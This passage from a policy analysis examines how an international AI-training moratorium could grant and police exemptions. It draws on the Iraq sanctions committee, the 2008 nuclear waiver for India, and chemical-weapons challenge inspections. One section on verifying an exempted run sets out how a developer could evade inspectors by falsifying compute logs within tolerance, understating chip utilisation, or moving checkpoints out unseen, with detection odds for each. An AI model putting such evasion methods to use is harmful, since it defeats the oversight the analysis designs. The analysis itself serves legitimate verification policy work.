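The two-member council approves nearly half of the dangerous runs because it has only two chances to notice a problem. This estimate somewhat understates the abilities of the United States and China, whose experts would surely notice more dangerous runs than an average elected member's would. If each noticed 70% of them, the council would approve only 9%.

Objections in the Iraq committee were far from independent. The United States accounted for 90% of the holds, whereas each of the 15 members would have accounted for about 7% if all had objected equally often. Requiring three members to object would probably have released most of those contracts, unless Washington had persuaded two others to join each hold.

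It may well have been able to do so, because allies tend to object together. Suppose the council consists of three blocs of five members, and each bloc acts as one and has a 5% chance of objecting. A harmless run then passes 86% of the time (0.95³), whether it takes one objection or three to block it. Blocs therefore make the one-objection rule more lenient, and the three-objection rule stricter, than if members decided independently. Requiring three objections would stop a country without allies from blocking anything, but would do little to restrain a country with several.

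Members also react to one another. Once the Americans had read a contract thoroughly, other governments had less reason to read it, and a country that privately shared their doubts could let them take the blame for objecting. A rule requiring three objections to block a contract, for example, would change this behaviour, because a government with real doubts would have to object itself.

The Iraq committee's figures show why the simple model can mislead. In 2002 the committee also handled 8,898 applications to send goods to Iraq outside the oil-for-food programme, under a no-objection procedure. It approved 43% of them, blocked 47% and put 9% on hold. The approval rate is close to the model's 46%, but almost certainly by coincidence, because applications for similar goods presumably met similar objections from the same few governments.

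### Choices for an AI review body

If the review body proposed to approve the Canadian medical run, an objection period of five working days would be too short. The United States used about 60 officials to check Iraq's purchases, though most were ordinary goods with a description and a manufacturer. Few governments could judge a training plan of 5×10^24 FLOP in a week, and the rest would either approve it unread or place a hold to gain time. The book treaty gives its agency 30 days to review runs below the limit, so a run above the limit should probably get at least as long. A bigger project could justify a longer period, just as the ISIL committee allows 30 days for bin Laden's assets. Small changes to an approved run, such as replacing a faulty batch of data, could go through in two working days, as amendments do in the North Korea committee.

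A member that places a hold should give a reason that the applicant can act on. "Missing specifications" was a legitimate complaint about the water trucks, but any member can make that complaint about any application. A better rule would require the member to name the information it wants and would end the hold within a set time after the developer supplies it, unless the member objects outright.

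A moratorium could also limit the permissible reasons for a hold, as the Goods Review List did. The list might cover training techniques and types of training data, such as computer code or papers on virology. If a rival found code in the medical developer's data, the hold would apply to the code, and the developer could drop it and train on the rest. A list would work less well for abilities. Inspectors could look for a detonator in a shipment, but listing an ability such as hacking would only restart the argument about forecasts.

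There is a strong case for making holds expire, but not for approving the proposal automatically when they do, as the ISIL committee does. The book treaty uses the same deemed approval for smaller runs. For a run above the limit, an expired hold could lead to a vote instead. For example, any member could hold the medical run for 30 days on its own but would need two others to continue the hold. This would give a single state time to examine the run closely without letting it stop the run alone. Washington and Beijing would lose their vetoes, as they would if a third body decided when the inspectors disagree.

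Even a hold that expires on time can leave the developer with an outdated training plan. If training efficiency kept improving threefold a year, after six months about 2.9×10^24 FLOP would produce as good a medical model as the original 5×10^24. The developer would still need an exemption, since this is nearly three times the limit, but it might have to submit a new plan or train with the old one.

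States will also argue about whether an objector can remain anonymous. When a member of the ISIL committee places a hold on a proposed listing, the committee tells the state that proposed it, but its guidelines do not clearly require it to identify the member. In the North Korea committee, outsiders learned from leaked documents and unnamed diplomats which members were blocking aid. Secrecy protects a small country that objects to a powerful one's project, and it may protect intelligence sources. But it also protects governments whose objections have nothing to do with safety, which is a larger problem if holds are to be a tool against rivals. One compromise is to name the objector to the applicant's government and the council at once, and to the public when the hold ends. In a two-member council, the applicant's government will know who objected anyway.

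The hardest choice is how much an objector may see. Applicants to the North Korea committee must disclose the quantity and, where possible, the make, model and manufacturer of their goods, along with the route, the payments, everyone involved and a plan to prevent diversion, according to the UN Security Council's *Humanitarian Exemption Requests*. The committee publishes its approval letters with the list of goods. A wheelchair's specification doesn't help anyone build a weapon, but the file on an efficient training run is far more sensitive, whether it is disclosed during an objection period or in an appeal.

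The Iraq reform suggests a way to limit that exposure. After 2002, the weapons inspectors and the IAEA read the applications and sent the committee those with listed items, so it could concentrate on the goods in dispute. The AI review body's technical staff could likewise read the developer's full code and give members a summary of the size of the run, the types of data, the safety tests and any listed item. A member that wanted more would have to place a hold and ask the staff specific questions. It would then have to trust their answers, and governments that distrust one another will be tempted to get their own people hired as staff.

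## What happened when suppliers contested the 2008 nuclear exemption for India?

In September 2008, 45 governments agreed to let India buy nuclear fuel and reactors abroad, although India had nuclear weapons and had never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Any one of them could have blocked the exemption. Several tried to attach conditions, but all gave way within 16 days under pressure from the United States.

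### The rule and the request

The Nuclear Suppliers Group is an association of countries that export nuclear material and equipment. Supplier governments founded it after India tested a nuclear explosive in 1974, breaking promises to Canada and the United States to use their exports peacefully. The group has no treaty. Its members agree on guidelines by consensus, and each applies them through its own export laws.

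A 1992 guideline allows most nuclear sales to a "non-nuclear-weapon state" only if that state puts its whole nuclear programme under IAEA safeguards, the agency's inspections and accounting checks. India was in this category despite its weapons because it had not exploded a device before 1967, as the Arms Control Association explains in *NSG, Congress Approve Nuclear Trade with India*. India would not open its weapons plants to inspectors, so it could buy very little.

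In July 2005 President Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh agreed on a way around the rule. India would separate its civilian reactors from its military ones and put the civilian ones under safeguards, and the United States would ask the group for a waiver. On 1 August 2008 the IAEA's Board unanimously approved the safeguards agreement, according to the *Suo-Motu Statement* that India's foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee (2008), made to parliament. The Board's decision settled how inspectors would work at the civilian sites, but the suppliers still had to decide whether anyone should sell to India.

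Small members knew the consensus rule gave them a veto. In May 2006 an Irish deputy reminded a minister that Ireland would be able to block the agreement, according to the Irish parliamentary record (Oireachtas, 2006).

### Fifty amendments

In mid-August 2008 more than 150 experts and organisations from 24 countries wrote to the members' foreign ministers, urging them to reject the waiver or attach conditions. The Arms Control Association's *Experts and Organizations from 24 Countries Call on Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2008) lists the mayors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki among the signatories. They wanted trade to end if India tested again, and they wanted a ban on selling India enrichment and reprocessing technology, which can produce bomb material as well as reactor fuel. They also wanted India to stop making bomb material before it received any waiver.

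The suppliers met in Vienna on 21 and 22 August to discuss an American draft with no such conditions. Austria, Ireland, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway and Switzerland made a joint statement, which Varadarajan (2008) published in *NSG statement by the 'Gang of Six'*. They promised their amendments would not hinder civilian cooperation. They added that every substantive amendment had a precedent in Security Council resolutions, members' own laws or existing supply agreements. This was a shrewd argument because a 2006 American law, the Hyde Act, already required an end to American trade if India tested, unless the president intervened. The American government was therefore asking other suppliers to accept looser terms than Congress had set for American companies.

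New Zealand's disarmament minister, Phil Goff, said members had proposed around 50 amendments, according to Scoop's *US-India civil nuclear agreement* (2008). Members mainly disagreed about testing, sensitive technology, a regular review of India's conduct, and whether to mention the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The meeting ended without a decision.

The objectors weakened their position by showing that they wanted a deal. A western European diplomat told Varadarajan, for *Conditions mooted for Indian nuclear waiver* (2008), that none of them was saying "we should not be doing this for India". New Zealand had not even asked India to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty or the treaty banning nuclear tests. The Americans could reasonably expect governments that were negotiating over terms to accept poor ones eventually.

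On 31 August India and the United States agreed on a new draft with two additions. Members would tell each other about their nuclear dealings with India, and any member could call for consultations if "circumstances" required them. In *Revised U.S. Proposal for India-Specific Exemption from Nuclear Suppliers Group*, Kimball (2008), who headed the Arms Control Association, called these changes cosmetic because the guidelines already allowed such consultations. He thought the group was highly unlikely to reach a decision that week.

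Two days before the suppliers met again, Howard Berman, who chaired the foreign affairs committee of the US House of Representatives, released answers that the Bush administration had asked him to keep private. The answers showed that American promises of fuel were not meant to protect India from the consequences of a nuclear test. The objectors could now quote Washington in support of their demand. But the release also caused a row in New Delhi, where the opposition accused Singh of hiding this, and it probably left India's negotiators even less able to accept a clause on testing.

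### Three days in Vienna

By the end of the first day, 4 September, only seven countries were holding out, according to *NSG Waiver for India* (Srivastava, 2008). The next day, Mukherjee reaffirmed India's "voluntary, unilateral moratorium" on testing and its policy of not using nuclear weapons first (*Statement by External Affairs Minister of India Shri Pranab Mukherjee*, 2008). He also promised that India would not spread enrichment or reprocessing technology and would sign an Additional Protocol, which gives the IAEA wider inspection powers.

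Almost everything in the statement was existing Indian policy. When reporters asked the US State Department's spokesman whether it added any binding commitment, he recommended that they read it (Oneindia, 2008). Yet Varadarajan's *NSG waiver enables member states to provide India full civil nuclear cooperation* (2008) reports that a European diplomat considered its circulation the turning point, though Ireland and several others rejected it as a substitute for explicit conditions. The statement may have mattered mainly because it gave reluctant governments something to show at home.

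On 5 September, small committees worked on each disputed point. The Americans took the proposed wording to the Indians, who accepted, changed or rejected it, and India approved a final draft shortly before 11:30 that night. India was helping to write the terms of its own exemption, though it was not a member of the group, while many members waited in the corridors. Varadarajan reported in *NSG update @ 2 a.m.* (2008) that one delegate said "the big players" were talking, meaning presidents and ministers on the telephone.

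Fitzgerald's *Ireland's 'David' succumbs to nuclear 'Goliaths'* describes the pressure on Ireland. The Irish prime minister, Brian Cowen, received a call from Britain's Gordon Brown and a letter from France's Nicolas Sarkozy, who pointed out that 25 of the 27 EU members supported the deal. Bush called Cowen that afternoon. An Irish source said the conversation was friendly and that Bush made no threats. A diplomat from another reluctant European country told Varadarajan that his government and several others had been "leaned on at the highest levels".

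The American official Dick Stratford assured congressional staff that the United States had made no side deals with the holdouts. Lewis (2008) reported in *What Happens in Vienna …* that some of the staff were suspicious because Stratford also admitted that the text had not changed in substance. The public evidence shows heavy lobbying but no bargain, though anyone who had made one would have had good reason to keep it from Congress.

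The accounts disagree about the order in which the objectors gave way. An Indian official told Varadarajan that China agreed first and New Zealand last, with Ireland and Austria in between. According to Stratford, all six of the original objectors were still holding out on Friday afternoon, and only Austria and New Zealand remained on Saturday morning. According to Srivastava, New Zealand gave way earlier, and Austria and Ireland were last. The accounts agree that Austria was among the last to give way and that the resistance collapsed in less than a day.

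China's role is less clear. Its delegates raised no specific objection but said they needed time to consult Beijing, and two senior officials left on Friday night. Srivastava reports that Bush called President Hu Jintao and that the Chinese delegation did not attend the last session. In *India Gets NSG Waiver*, Lewis (2008) wrote that China had apparently tried to block the waiver behind the scenes, and wondered what Washington had traded for China's cooperation.

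The Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted the exemption by consensus, according to its *NSG Public Statement* (2008). The news reached the Indian delegation shortly before noon on 6 September. One diplomat told Reuters that "complete silence" followed the decision.

### What the objectors got

| Issue | What the objectors wanted | What the waiver contains |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear testing | An automatic end to trade after a test | A reference to India's voluntary moratorium, and consultations if a member asks for them |
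| Enrichment and reprocessing | A ban on sales to India | The existing guideline that suppliers "exercise restraint" |
| Review | Regular checks on India's conduct | Members report certain approved sales at each annual meeting |
| Additional Protocol | India's signature | A note that India has committed itself to signing |

The closest thing to a condition in the waiver is the opening of paragraph 3. The published text, the IAEA's *INFCIRC/734 (Corrected)*, bases the new policy on "the commitments and actions mentioned above", as India had restated them on 5 September, but adds "without prejudice to national positions thereon". Argentina and Brazil, which wanted their own enrichment industries, had asked for those words, and Indian officials thought they weakened the link between India's promises and the waiver.

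India did not get everything it wanted either. An earlier draft provided for its "participation" in decisions on future guidelines, but the final text offers only "consultations", Rediff noted.

The objectors failed to secure an automatic end to trade if India tested a nuclear weapon. The members would meet after a test, but they could end trade as a group only by consensus. A single supplier could therefore keep the exemption in place, just as a single supplier could have blocked it before 6 September. Each supplier could still stop its own sales, because the waiver permits trade but does not require it.

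The objectors had more success in restricting sales of enrichment and reprocessing technology, but it took three years. The group was already negotiating stricter general rules, and many members expected these to exclude India. In the meantime they privately agreed not to sell India sensitive technology in the "foreseeable future", according to a Washington Post report described in Rediff's *Behind-the-scene truth of NSG waiver* (2008). In return for a quick House vote on the US agreement with India, Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice also promised Berman that her government would make a ban on such sales to countries outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty its "highest priority" in the group.

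In 2011 the members agreed on the stricter rules, under which suppliers should authorise sensitive exports only to countries whose safeguards cover their whole nuclear programme (later text reproduced by the Turkish think tank EDAM, 2012). The change applied to India too, because the waiver had left these exports subject to the ordinary guidelines. India protested, and several suppliers assured it that their cooperation would continue.

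### The statements read out afterwards

Several governments recorded their own interpretations after the group adopted the waiver. New Zealand expected that after an Indian nuclear test "this exemption will become null and void". Japan declared that "the logical consequence is to terminate trade", according to Kimball (2008). Ireland recorded its understanding that no member currently intended to sell India enrichment or reprocessing technology.

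These statements have almost no legal weight. The guidelines are not a treaty, so a court had nothing to enforce, and a government cannot add a condition to a text that 45 members have adopted just by stating its own interpretation. A European diplomat pointed out that the statements were in the group's internal records and that members could refer to them later. This makes them useful in an argument, but they do not bind governments that disagree.

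India disagreed. In his *Statement by Minister of External Affairs Mr. Pranab Mukherjee* (2008), Mukherjee called the result a "clean waiver". He had earlier told parliament, in a debate on India's agreement with the United States, that India "has the sovereign right to test" (Parliament of India, *Statement made by the Minister of External Affairs*). Lewis saw a "potential trainwreck", because India believed it had protected its fuel supply against the consequences of a test, while the suppliers believed they could isolate India again.

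The promises had more effect in separate agreements between India and its suppliers. Mukherjee told parliament that the waiver was a passport and that India would collect visas. When Japan signed its nuclear agreement with India in 2016, the two sides also signed a note in which the Japanese delegation described Mukherjee's 2008 statement as an essential basis for their cooperation. So a supplier that cared about testing could still insist on its own terms, though India could buy from suppliers that cared less.

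### Did the waiver weaken the rules or extend them?

Kimball called the waiver "a nonproliferation disaster of historic proportions". Other countries had given up nuclear weapons partly in exchange for access to civilian technology, and India had now obtained that access while keeping its weapons. He also feared that imported fuel would free India's scarce domestic uranium for bombs and that Pakistan would follow suit. Japanese organisations, including groups representing atomic bomb survivors, protested that the decision risked "shaking the foundations" of the treaty system, according to CNIC's *Japanese Groups Protest NSG Exemption for India*.

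Supporters thought the old rule was achieving little. Srivastava argued that India was not going to disarm and that the treaty could not admit it as a nuclear power. The deal would put 14 of India's 22 reactors under permanent safeguards, and about 90% of its facilities over time. Ireland's foreign minister told parliament that only six reactors had been under safeguards before, as The Irish Times reported in *Higgins accuses Government of 'rolling over' on Indian nuclear deal*. The IAEA's director, Mohamed ElBaradei, also supported the deal.

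India's own conduct has so far supported the case for the exemption. India has not tested again, and by the end of 2014 it had put the 14 reactors under safeguards and brought its Additional Protocol into force. Imported uranium also eased a shortage that had kept its power stations running well below capacity.

The waiver's effect on India's weapons is less clear. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimates that India's arsenal grew from 60 or 70 warheads in 2008 to about 180 in early 2025. Pakistan's grew from about 60 to about 170 without a waiver, so much of India's growth might have happened anyway. These figures don't show whether imported fuel made that growth easier.

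The precedent did more visible damage. China had joined the group in 2004, shortly after signing a contract to build a second reactor for Pakistan at Chashma. In October 2008, a month after the waiver, Pakistan's foreign minister announced that China would help to build two more. China claimed that its earlier commitments covered the new reactors, so it never asked for an exemption, and the group failed to stop it. China has since supplied two larger reactors at Karachi and begun work on another at Chashma. India's exemption was not the only cause, since the plans were older than the waiver, but it left the United States unable to object convincingly when China gave Pakistan special treatment.

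After receiving the exemption, India applied to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group in May 2016, and Pakistan applied a week later. Neither had joined by 2026. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand again had doubts, but the main obstacle was China, which argued that a rule admitting India should admit Pakistan too. The analyst Mark Hibbs reported in 2024 that several other significant suppliers also did not want India admitted, even though some officially supported its application in principle.

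### The price of a small state's veto

China has therefore held out for ten years under the same consensus rule that Ireland relied on for a day or two, because it could withstand more political pressure than Ireland. According to Fitzgerald, Austrian diplomats told the Irish that three objectors were "too few, we're too exposed politically". An Irish source said that Ireland had never considered going it alone and "cannot be expected to be the conscience of the world".

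A group of objectors like this can collapse when one member drops out. Suppose the great powers apply 12 units of pressure in total, divided equally among the remaining objectors, and each objector will bear up to 3 units to get its condition. Six objectors face 2 units each and four face 3 each, so both groups hold. If one of the four drops out for its own reasons, the remaining three face 4 units each and all give way. Each objector formally has a veto, but in this example at least four must hold out for any of them to use it. An Indian official told Varadarajan about the tactic that follows from this, saying that "none of them wanted to be the last man standing".

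Ireland also had little to gain at home by refusing the exemption. Irish officials were surprised at the lack of public debate, and one source mentioned the prospect of Indian investment. The campaigners had persuaded experts in 24 countries, but a government that expects a veto to harm its interests has little reason to use one if its voters won't notice.

By acting together in August, the objectors still delayed the waiver by two weeks and obtained the consultation clause, Mukherjee's statement and the reference to the guidelines on sensitive exports. The Carnegie Endowment (2008) considered the group's approval in some respects inevitable, because major suppliers expected to profit from it. If so, the objectors' influence was over the terms, and it was greatest before the presidents started telephoning.

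### When a leading AI state wants the exemption

Ireland would have no veto under the two-power agreement. Under the book treaty, six council members would have to object to block an exemption. The United States had to win over every objector in Vienna, but if six members objected on that council, it would need to win over only one.

A secret ballot might help, because leaders would not know which last holdouts to telephone, but it would have the same drawback as anonymous holds.

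Small states should also worry about what happens after the vote. Suppose the United States asked for a standing exemption for safety research on models up to 10^25 FLOP and promised that no company would use the results to build more capable models. If the council accepted this as a promise, as the suppliers accepted Mukherjee's, ending the exemption after a breach might need another decision, which America's friends could block. With an expiry date, the United States would instead have to win another vote to keep the exemption.

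Another safeguard is to end an exemption automatically, but this requires a trigger that everyone can recognise. A nuclear test usually qualifies, and so would training past a declared number of operations. It would be much harder to establish that a company had used a safety experiment to improve its next model.

In one respect, small states would be in a weaker position under an AI moratorium than they were in 2008. India needed the group's permission because it wanted other countries' uranium and reactors. The United States and China could train a forbidden model on chips they already own, and instead of seeking an exemption they might claim that an earlier commitment covers the run, as China did with Pakistan. Objections would carry more weight from countries that supply something the leading powers need. The Netherlands, one of the six objectors in 2008, is home to ASML, the only maker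 of the lithography machines used to produce the most advanced chips.

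## Could a state demand an inspection of another state's exempted run?

A state that failed to stop an exemption may later suspect that the developer is breaking the exemption's conditions and want the data centre inspected. Both draft agreements allow challenge inspections, which are short-notice inspections of a site that another state suspects. The idea comes from the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of a council vote to stop it. The book treaty instead requires a majority of its council to approve the inspection, and the two-power agreement requires both the United States and China to agree.

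### A chemical challenge inspection, hour by hour

Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member state demand that inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) visit any place under another member's control. The accuser sends its request to the OPCW's Director-General and its Executive Council of 41 governments. The request must describe the site, the suspected breach and the information behind the suspicion. The Director-General checks only that the request is complete. The accuser can withhold the site's exact location until the Director-General has to tell the accused state where it is.

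*Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, an annex to the Chemical Weapons Convention, sets the timetable, which counts hours from the inspectors' arrival in the country.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| At least 12 hours before arrival | The Director-General sends the accused state the request and the location |
| Within 12 hours of receiving the request | Three quarters of the Council can stop the inspection |
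| Hour 0 | The inspectors arrive and present their mandate |
| By hour 12 | The accused state starts recording every vehicle that leaves the site |
| By hour 24 | It accepts the perimeter in the request or proposes a wider one |
| By hour 36 | It has taken the inspectors to the site |
| By hour 108 | It lets them in, even if the two sides still disagree about the perimeter |
| For up to 84 hours | They inspect, unless the state agrees to a longer visit |
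| 72 hours after they return to their office | They submit a preliminary report |
| 20 days after the inspection | The accused state receives a draft of the final report and can ask the OPCW to take out unrelated secrets |
| 30 days after the inspection | The inspectors submit the final report, which then goes to every member |

The wait is much shorter at most plants that the state has already declared to the OPCW. The inspectors must reach the perimeter within 24 hours of arrival, and the state must let them in after a briefing and discussion of at most three hours. Declared plants are the better comparison for an exempted training run, which would take place at a declared data centre. Notice, entry and inspection would then take about five days, and the final report could take up to 30 more. If the Canadian medical run continued, it could complete about half of its 71 days of training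 before other states read the final report.

Inside the site, the inspectors and the inspected state negotiate what the inspectors may see, a process called managed access. The state can remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers, or limit inspectors to a share of the buildings that they choose at random. It can also limit chemical analysis to whether a sample contains a listed chemical. In return, it must make "every reasonable effort" to show by other means that whatever it has hidden is harmless. The inspectors must start with the least intrusive methods and may not collect information clearly unrelated to the suspected breach.

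### Frivolous and abusive requests

The Chemical Weapons Convention requires states to refrain from unfounded inspection requests. The Executive Council can stop an inspection within 12 hours of receiving the request if it finds the request "frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope" of the treaty. Stopping it takes the votes of 31 of the 41 members, and neither the state requesting the inspection nor the state to be inspected can vote. If both sit on the Council, 39 members can vote, and the inspection goes ahead if nine of them abstain or miss the meeting. The Director-General's staff keep preparing for the inspection while the Council debates.

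After the final report, the Council reviews whether there was a breach and whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection. If it finds abuse, it must examine whether the accuser should pay some of the inspection's costs, which is the only penalty for abuse that Article IX names. A government that wanted to harass a rival might be willing to pay that. The negotiators seem to have accepted this risk because a politically divided council would otherwise block justified inspections too.

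Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, by contrast, an on-site inspection would go ahead only if at least 30 of the 51 council members voted for it. They would have 96 hours to decide. China had wanted a two-thirds majority, and 30 was a compromise. A request that 40% of a council supported and 60% opposed would therefore go ahead under the chemical convention and fail under the test-ban treaty. The test-ban rule is untested because the treaty has never entered into force.

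### Special inspections and North Korea

The IAEA can ask for a special inspection without waiting for one state to accuse another. Scher and colleagues cite its attempt to carry one out in North Korea as a precedent for acting on intelligence that governments provide.

North Korea had told the IAEA in 1992 that it had separated a small amount of plutonium only once. The inspectors' samples suggested it had done so several times. American satellite photographs also showed two undeclared sites that looked like stores for nuclear waste that might have settled the question. Hans Blix, the agency's Director-General, asked for a special inspection of both sites on 9 February 1993, and North Korea refused. On 25 February the IAEA's Board gave North Korea a month to comply. On 12 March North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

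On 1 April, 51 days after Blix's request, the Board found North Korea in breach of its safeguards agreement and reported it to the Security Council. The request had an effect, because the refusal gave the Board much of its case, but the inspectors never got into the two sites. North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June, a day before it would have taken effect, and a 1994 agreement with the United States postponed the question of its past plutonium production.

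A refusal would probably have a similar benefit under an AI agreement. A state that kept inspectors out of a data centre would be in breach whatever was inside, so other governments could respond without first proving what the developer had done.

### Why has nobody used the chemical procedure?

No state appears to have requested a challenge inspection in the 29 years since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect, although several have accused others of breaking it. The United States has accused Iran, Russia and Syria, for instance, and Cuba has accused the United States over its base at Guantánamo Bay.

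One explanation is that states had better tools. *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Trapp, 2019) describes how the OPCW dealt with shortcomings through informal clarification, technical assistance and Council decisions that set targets for a state to meet. Trapp, a former OPCW official, thinks this worked well until sarin and chlorine were used in Syria's war, after which the organisation's governing bodies became polarised. Supporters of the procedure could also argue that the threat of an inspection has deterred cheating.

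Syria is strong evidence against the argument from deterrence. It joined the Convention in 2013 and declared what was supposed to be its full stockpile. Since Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024, inspectors and the new Syrian authorities have found large quantities of undeclared chemical weapons, according to The Times of Israel's *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (2026). Governments had suspected for years that the declaration was incomplete, but none asked for an inspection.

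Governments may have held back from requesting inspections because they feared that inspectors would find nothing. An accused state can have up to five days between notice and access, and it would cite a clean report for years afterwards. A request must also give the grounds for suspicion, which can expose an intelligence source. The accuser may also expect a retaliatory request to inspect one of its own military sites. These fears are all plausible, but governments seldom explain why they did not request an inspection, so it is hard to tell which matters most.

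*Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the American-led coalition should have requested an inspection in April 2018, after the chemical attack on Douma, instead of bombing Syrian sites a week later. It also questions the choice of one target, a suspected laboratory. Inspectors could have examined it, and fear that they would find nothing is a poor reason to bomb it instead. But the coalition also wanted to punish the attack, which an inspection would not have done.

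In many recent cases, governments have been more concerned with who used a weapon than with what a particular building contains. In November 2026, the British government told the OPCW's members that Russian forces were using riot control agents against Ukrainian troops, and said the "necessary next step" was for the OPCW to identify those responsible (Department for Energy Security & Net Zero, *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*).

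A lack of money could also obstruct inspections. The Times of Israel reported that the OPCW is short of a quarter of its $91 million annual budget, mostly because the United States has not paid its full contribution, and that its Director-General planned to pause operational activities in December. Under the two-power agreement, the Executive Council's members fund the regular budget, so the United States or China could weaken the inspectors by paying late.

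### Challenge inspections in the AI drafts

Under the treaty on the If Anyone Builds It website, any member state can ask for a challenge inspection. The Executive Council can approve one only if it has "credible information about dangerous AI activities" and a majority, eight of its 15 members, votes in favor. The inspected state must then open the site within 24 hours. While they wait, officials can watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. A state need not accept more than 20 inspections a year, though the Council can change the limit by majority vote.

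Scher and colleagues' two-power agreement keeps all of this except the vote. Its Council must approve an inspection by consensus, so either power could block one at its own sites. The chemical weapons negotiators avoided consensus for this reason. According to a legal commentary that Trapp cites, possible breaches need prompt decisions, which a consensus rule could easily block.

Access within 24 hours is faster than anything in the Chemical Weapons Convention, but delay before the vote could cancel the advantage. Neither AI draft sets a deadline for the Council to decide or hides the location from the accused state, which may have a seat on the Council, so a developer could learn of the suspicion days before the 24 hours begin. The Convention combines a default in favour of inspection with late disclosure of the location, and the AI drafts include neither.

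Both the inspected state and the state that requested the inspection must also approve the members of the team. This should not cause much delay if the parties agree on a list of inspectors beforehand, as both drafts intend. The Chemical Weapons Convention does not require approval of each team, but it excludes nationals of both states.

A state could encourage allies to request inspections of harmless sites until it reached the annual limit of 20, then refuse the rest. The need for eight votes makes this unlikely. It would be simpler not to count inspections of exempted runs towards the limit, since a state that accepts an exemption can reasonably expect more scrutiny.

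A challenge inspection of a declared run would add little for the United States or China, because the two-power agreement already puts their inspectors on site and provides for continuous verification of every declared cluster. A third country has no inspector there and needs both powers' consent to send one. Any state might still want a challenge inspection of another site, such as an undeclared cluster where the developer was secretly continuing to train its model.

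### What could inspectors check at an exempted run?

The conditions for the medical run might be at most 5×10^24 FLOP, approved code and techniques, medical data only, and regular checkpoints (saved copies of the partly trained model). Some of these conditions are much easier to verify than others.

| Condition | What inspectors can do now | What is still a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | Count servers and compare serial numbers with the state's register | Chips that report their own use and resist tampering |
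| Total FLOP | Calculate an upper limit from the chips and the time; read power meters and logs | A trustworthy count from the chips themselves |
| Code and techniques | Read the code and compare it with the list of approved techniques | Proof that the chips run the same code |
| Data | Read a random sample of the files | Proof that the model trained on these files and no others |
| Checkpoints | Test their abilities | Tests that reliably rule out a dangerous ability |
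| The training record | Re-run parts of it, as researchers have done with small models | Re-running parts of a very large run whose operator is trying to cheat |

Counting the chips would be the easy part of an inspection. The developer's 2,048 chips would fill 256 of the usual eight-chip servers, which a small team could probably check in a day. The IAEA already monitors nuclear sites with over 1,400 cameras, 400 sensors and 23,000 seals, according to figures that Scher and colleagues quote.

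The total FLOP is harder to establish. The earlier calculation assumed that the cluster would achieve 40% of its peak speed. At full speed it would perform 1.25×10^25 operations in 71 days, two and a half times what the exemption allows, so the number of chips and the dates only rule out totals above 1.25×10^25. If the developer reached 60% but logged 40%, it would train to 7.5×10^24 FLOP with the same chips in the same 71 days. Power readings would help a little, but a chip that is waiting for data still uses a good deal of electricity. Inspectors would need to examine the logs, which the developer itself writes.

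Inspectors could check the logs by re-running part of the training. Starting from one checkpoint, with the declared code and data, they should get a result very close to the next checkpoint. A separate cluster of 512 chips could repeat about 1.2% of the medical run in the 84 hours that a chemical inspection may last. Suppose the record consists of 1,000 segments and the inspectors re-run 12 at random. If the developer falsified 20% of the segments, they have a 93% chance of catching at least one, but only a 22% chance if it falsified 2%. They also have to tolerate small differences, because the same training rarely gives exactly the same numbers on different machines, and a careful developer could keep its falsifications within that tolerance.

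The same arithmetic applies to the data. If 1% of the files contain computer code, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If only one file in 10,000 does, the chance is 3%. But it would be hard to teach a model much programming with so little code, so missing it would matter less.

Researchers have put much of their effort into distinguishing training from inference. Scher and colleagues note that training needs much faster connections between chips than inference does, so slow cables would prevent it. This work helps find secret training at other data centres. At an exempted run, everyone already knows that the chips are training, so the question is whether they are training the declared model on the declared data.

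Secure features inside the chips might solve this problem, but they are not ready. Aarne, Fist and Withers estimated in 2024 that strong versions would take two to five years to develop, and Scher and colleagues use that estimate. Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress by November 2025, though they hoped that engineers could retrofit existing chips in one to two years if states were already tracking them. Until then, they expect that inspectors will have to stay on site or that the chips will have to be switched off.

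Even perfect checks would show only whether the developer had kept to its conditions, not whether the exemption was wise. A checkpoint that was surprisingly good at general tasks could suggest that it was unwise. Under the chemical rules, inspectors could not look for such evidence if it was clearly unrelated to the suspected breach. An AI agreement should let them report such evidence if they come across it, but to the body that grants exemptions, since the developer would have done nothing wrong.

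### Trade and military secrets

Training methods are especially hard to protect from inspectors. An inspector who has seen a chemical plant may remember a temperature or a catalyst, which is useful to a competitor with a similar plant. An inspector who has read training code may remember a technique that cuts the number of training operations by one third, and could explain it in a few sentences.

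Scher and colleagues propose that inspectors read the code and data on site, under supervision, and take no data or storage devices away. A log would record what they opened. After a challenge inspection, they would report only what is pertinent to the agreement. But the technical body must pass inspection results to the United States and China unfiltered, like everything else it receives. Whatever the inspectors reported about the Canadian run would therefore reach both governments, and both countries have AI companies.

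The draft gives military computing extra protection. More sensitive sites might have more automated monitoring and fewer visits by foreign inspectors. This may be the only way to get armed forces to accept verification, but exempted runs at military data centres are the ones other states would most want to inspect. It might be better to require exempted runs to be done at civilian sites.

An inspection must protect the developer's secrets, but it must also stop the developer's own staff from carrying evidence away. Chemical weapons inspectors may not search people leaving a site. That matters little when the evidence is a tank of liquid, but a model checkpoint fits on a drive in someone's pocket. Both AI drafts let officials search people and vehicles during the 24-hour wait, but neither mentions the data centre's internet connection, which would be the easiest way to get a checkpoint out.

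The chemical rule that limits an analysis to the presence or absence of listed chemicals could be adapted for AI. Software could search the medical developer's training data for computer code and report only whether it found any, so the inspectors would not need to read patients' records. Both sides would have to examine the software first, the developer to check that it copied nothing and the accuser to check that it would recognise code in an unusual format.

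## Could a state bring another's exemption before a court or tribunal?

A state that objects to the exemption itself, rather than the developer's conduct, might ask a court to rule on it. Australia won such a case in 2014, when the International Court of Justice ruled against Japan's exemption from the ban on commercial whaling. The case took nearly four years, and the Court could hear it only because both countries had already accepted its jurisdiction, which the United States and China have not done.

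### The research exemption for whaling

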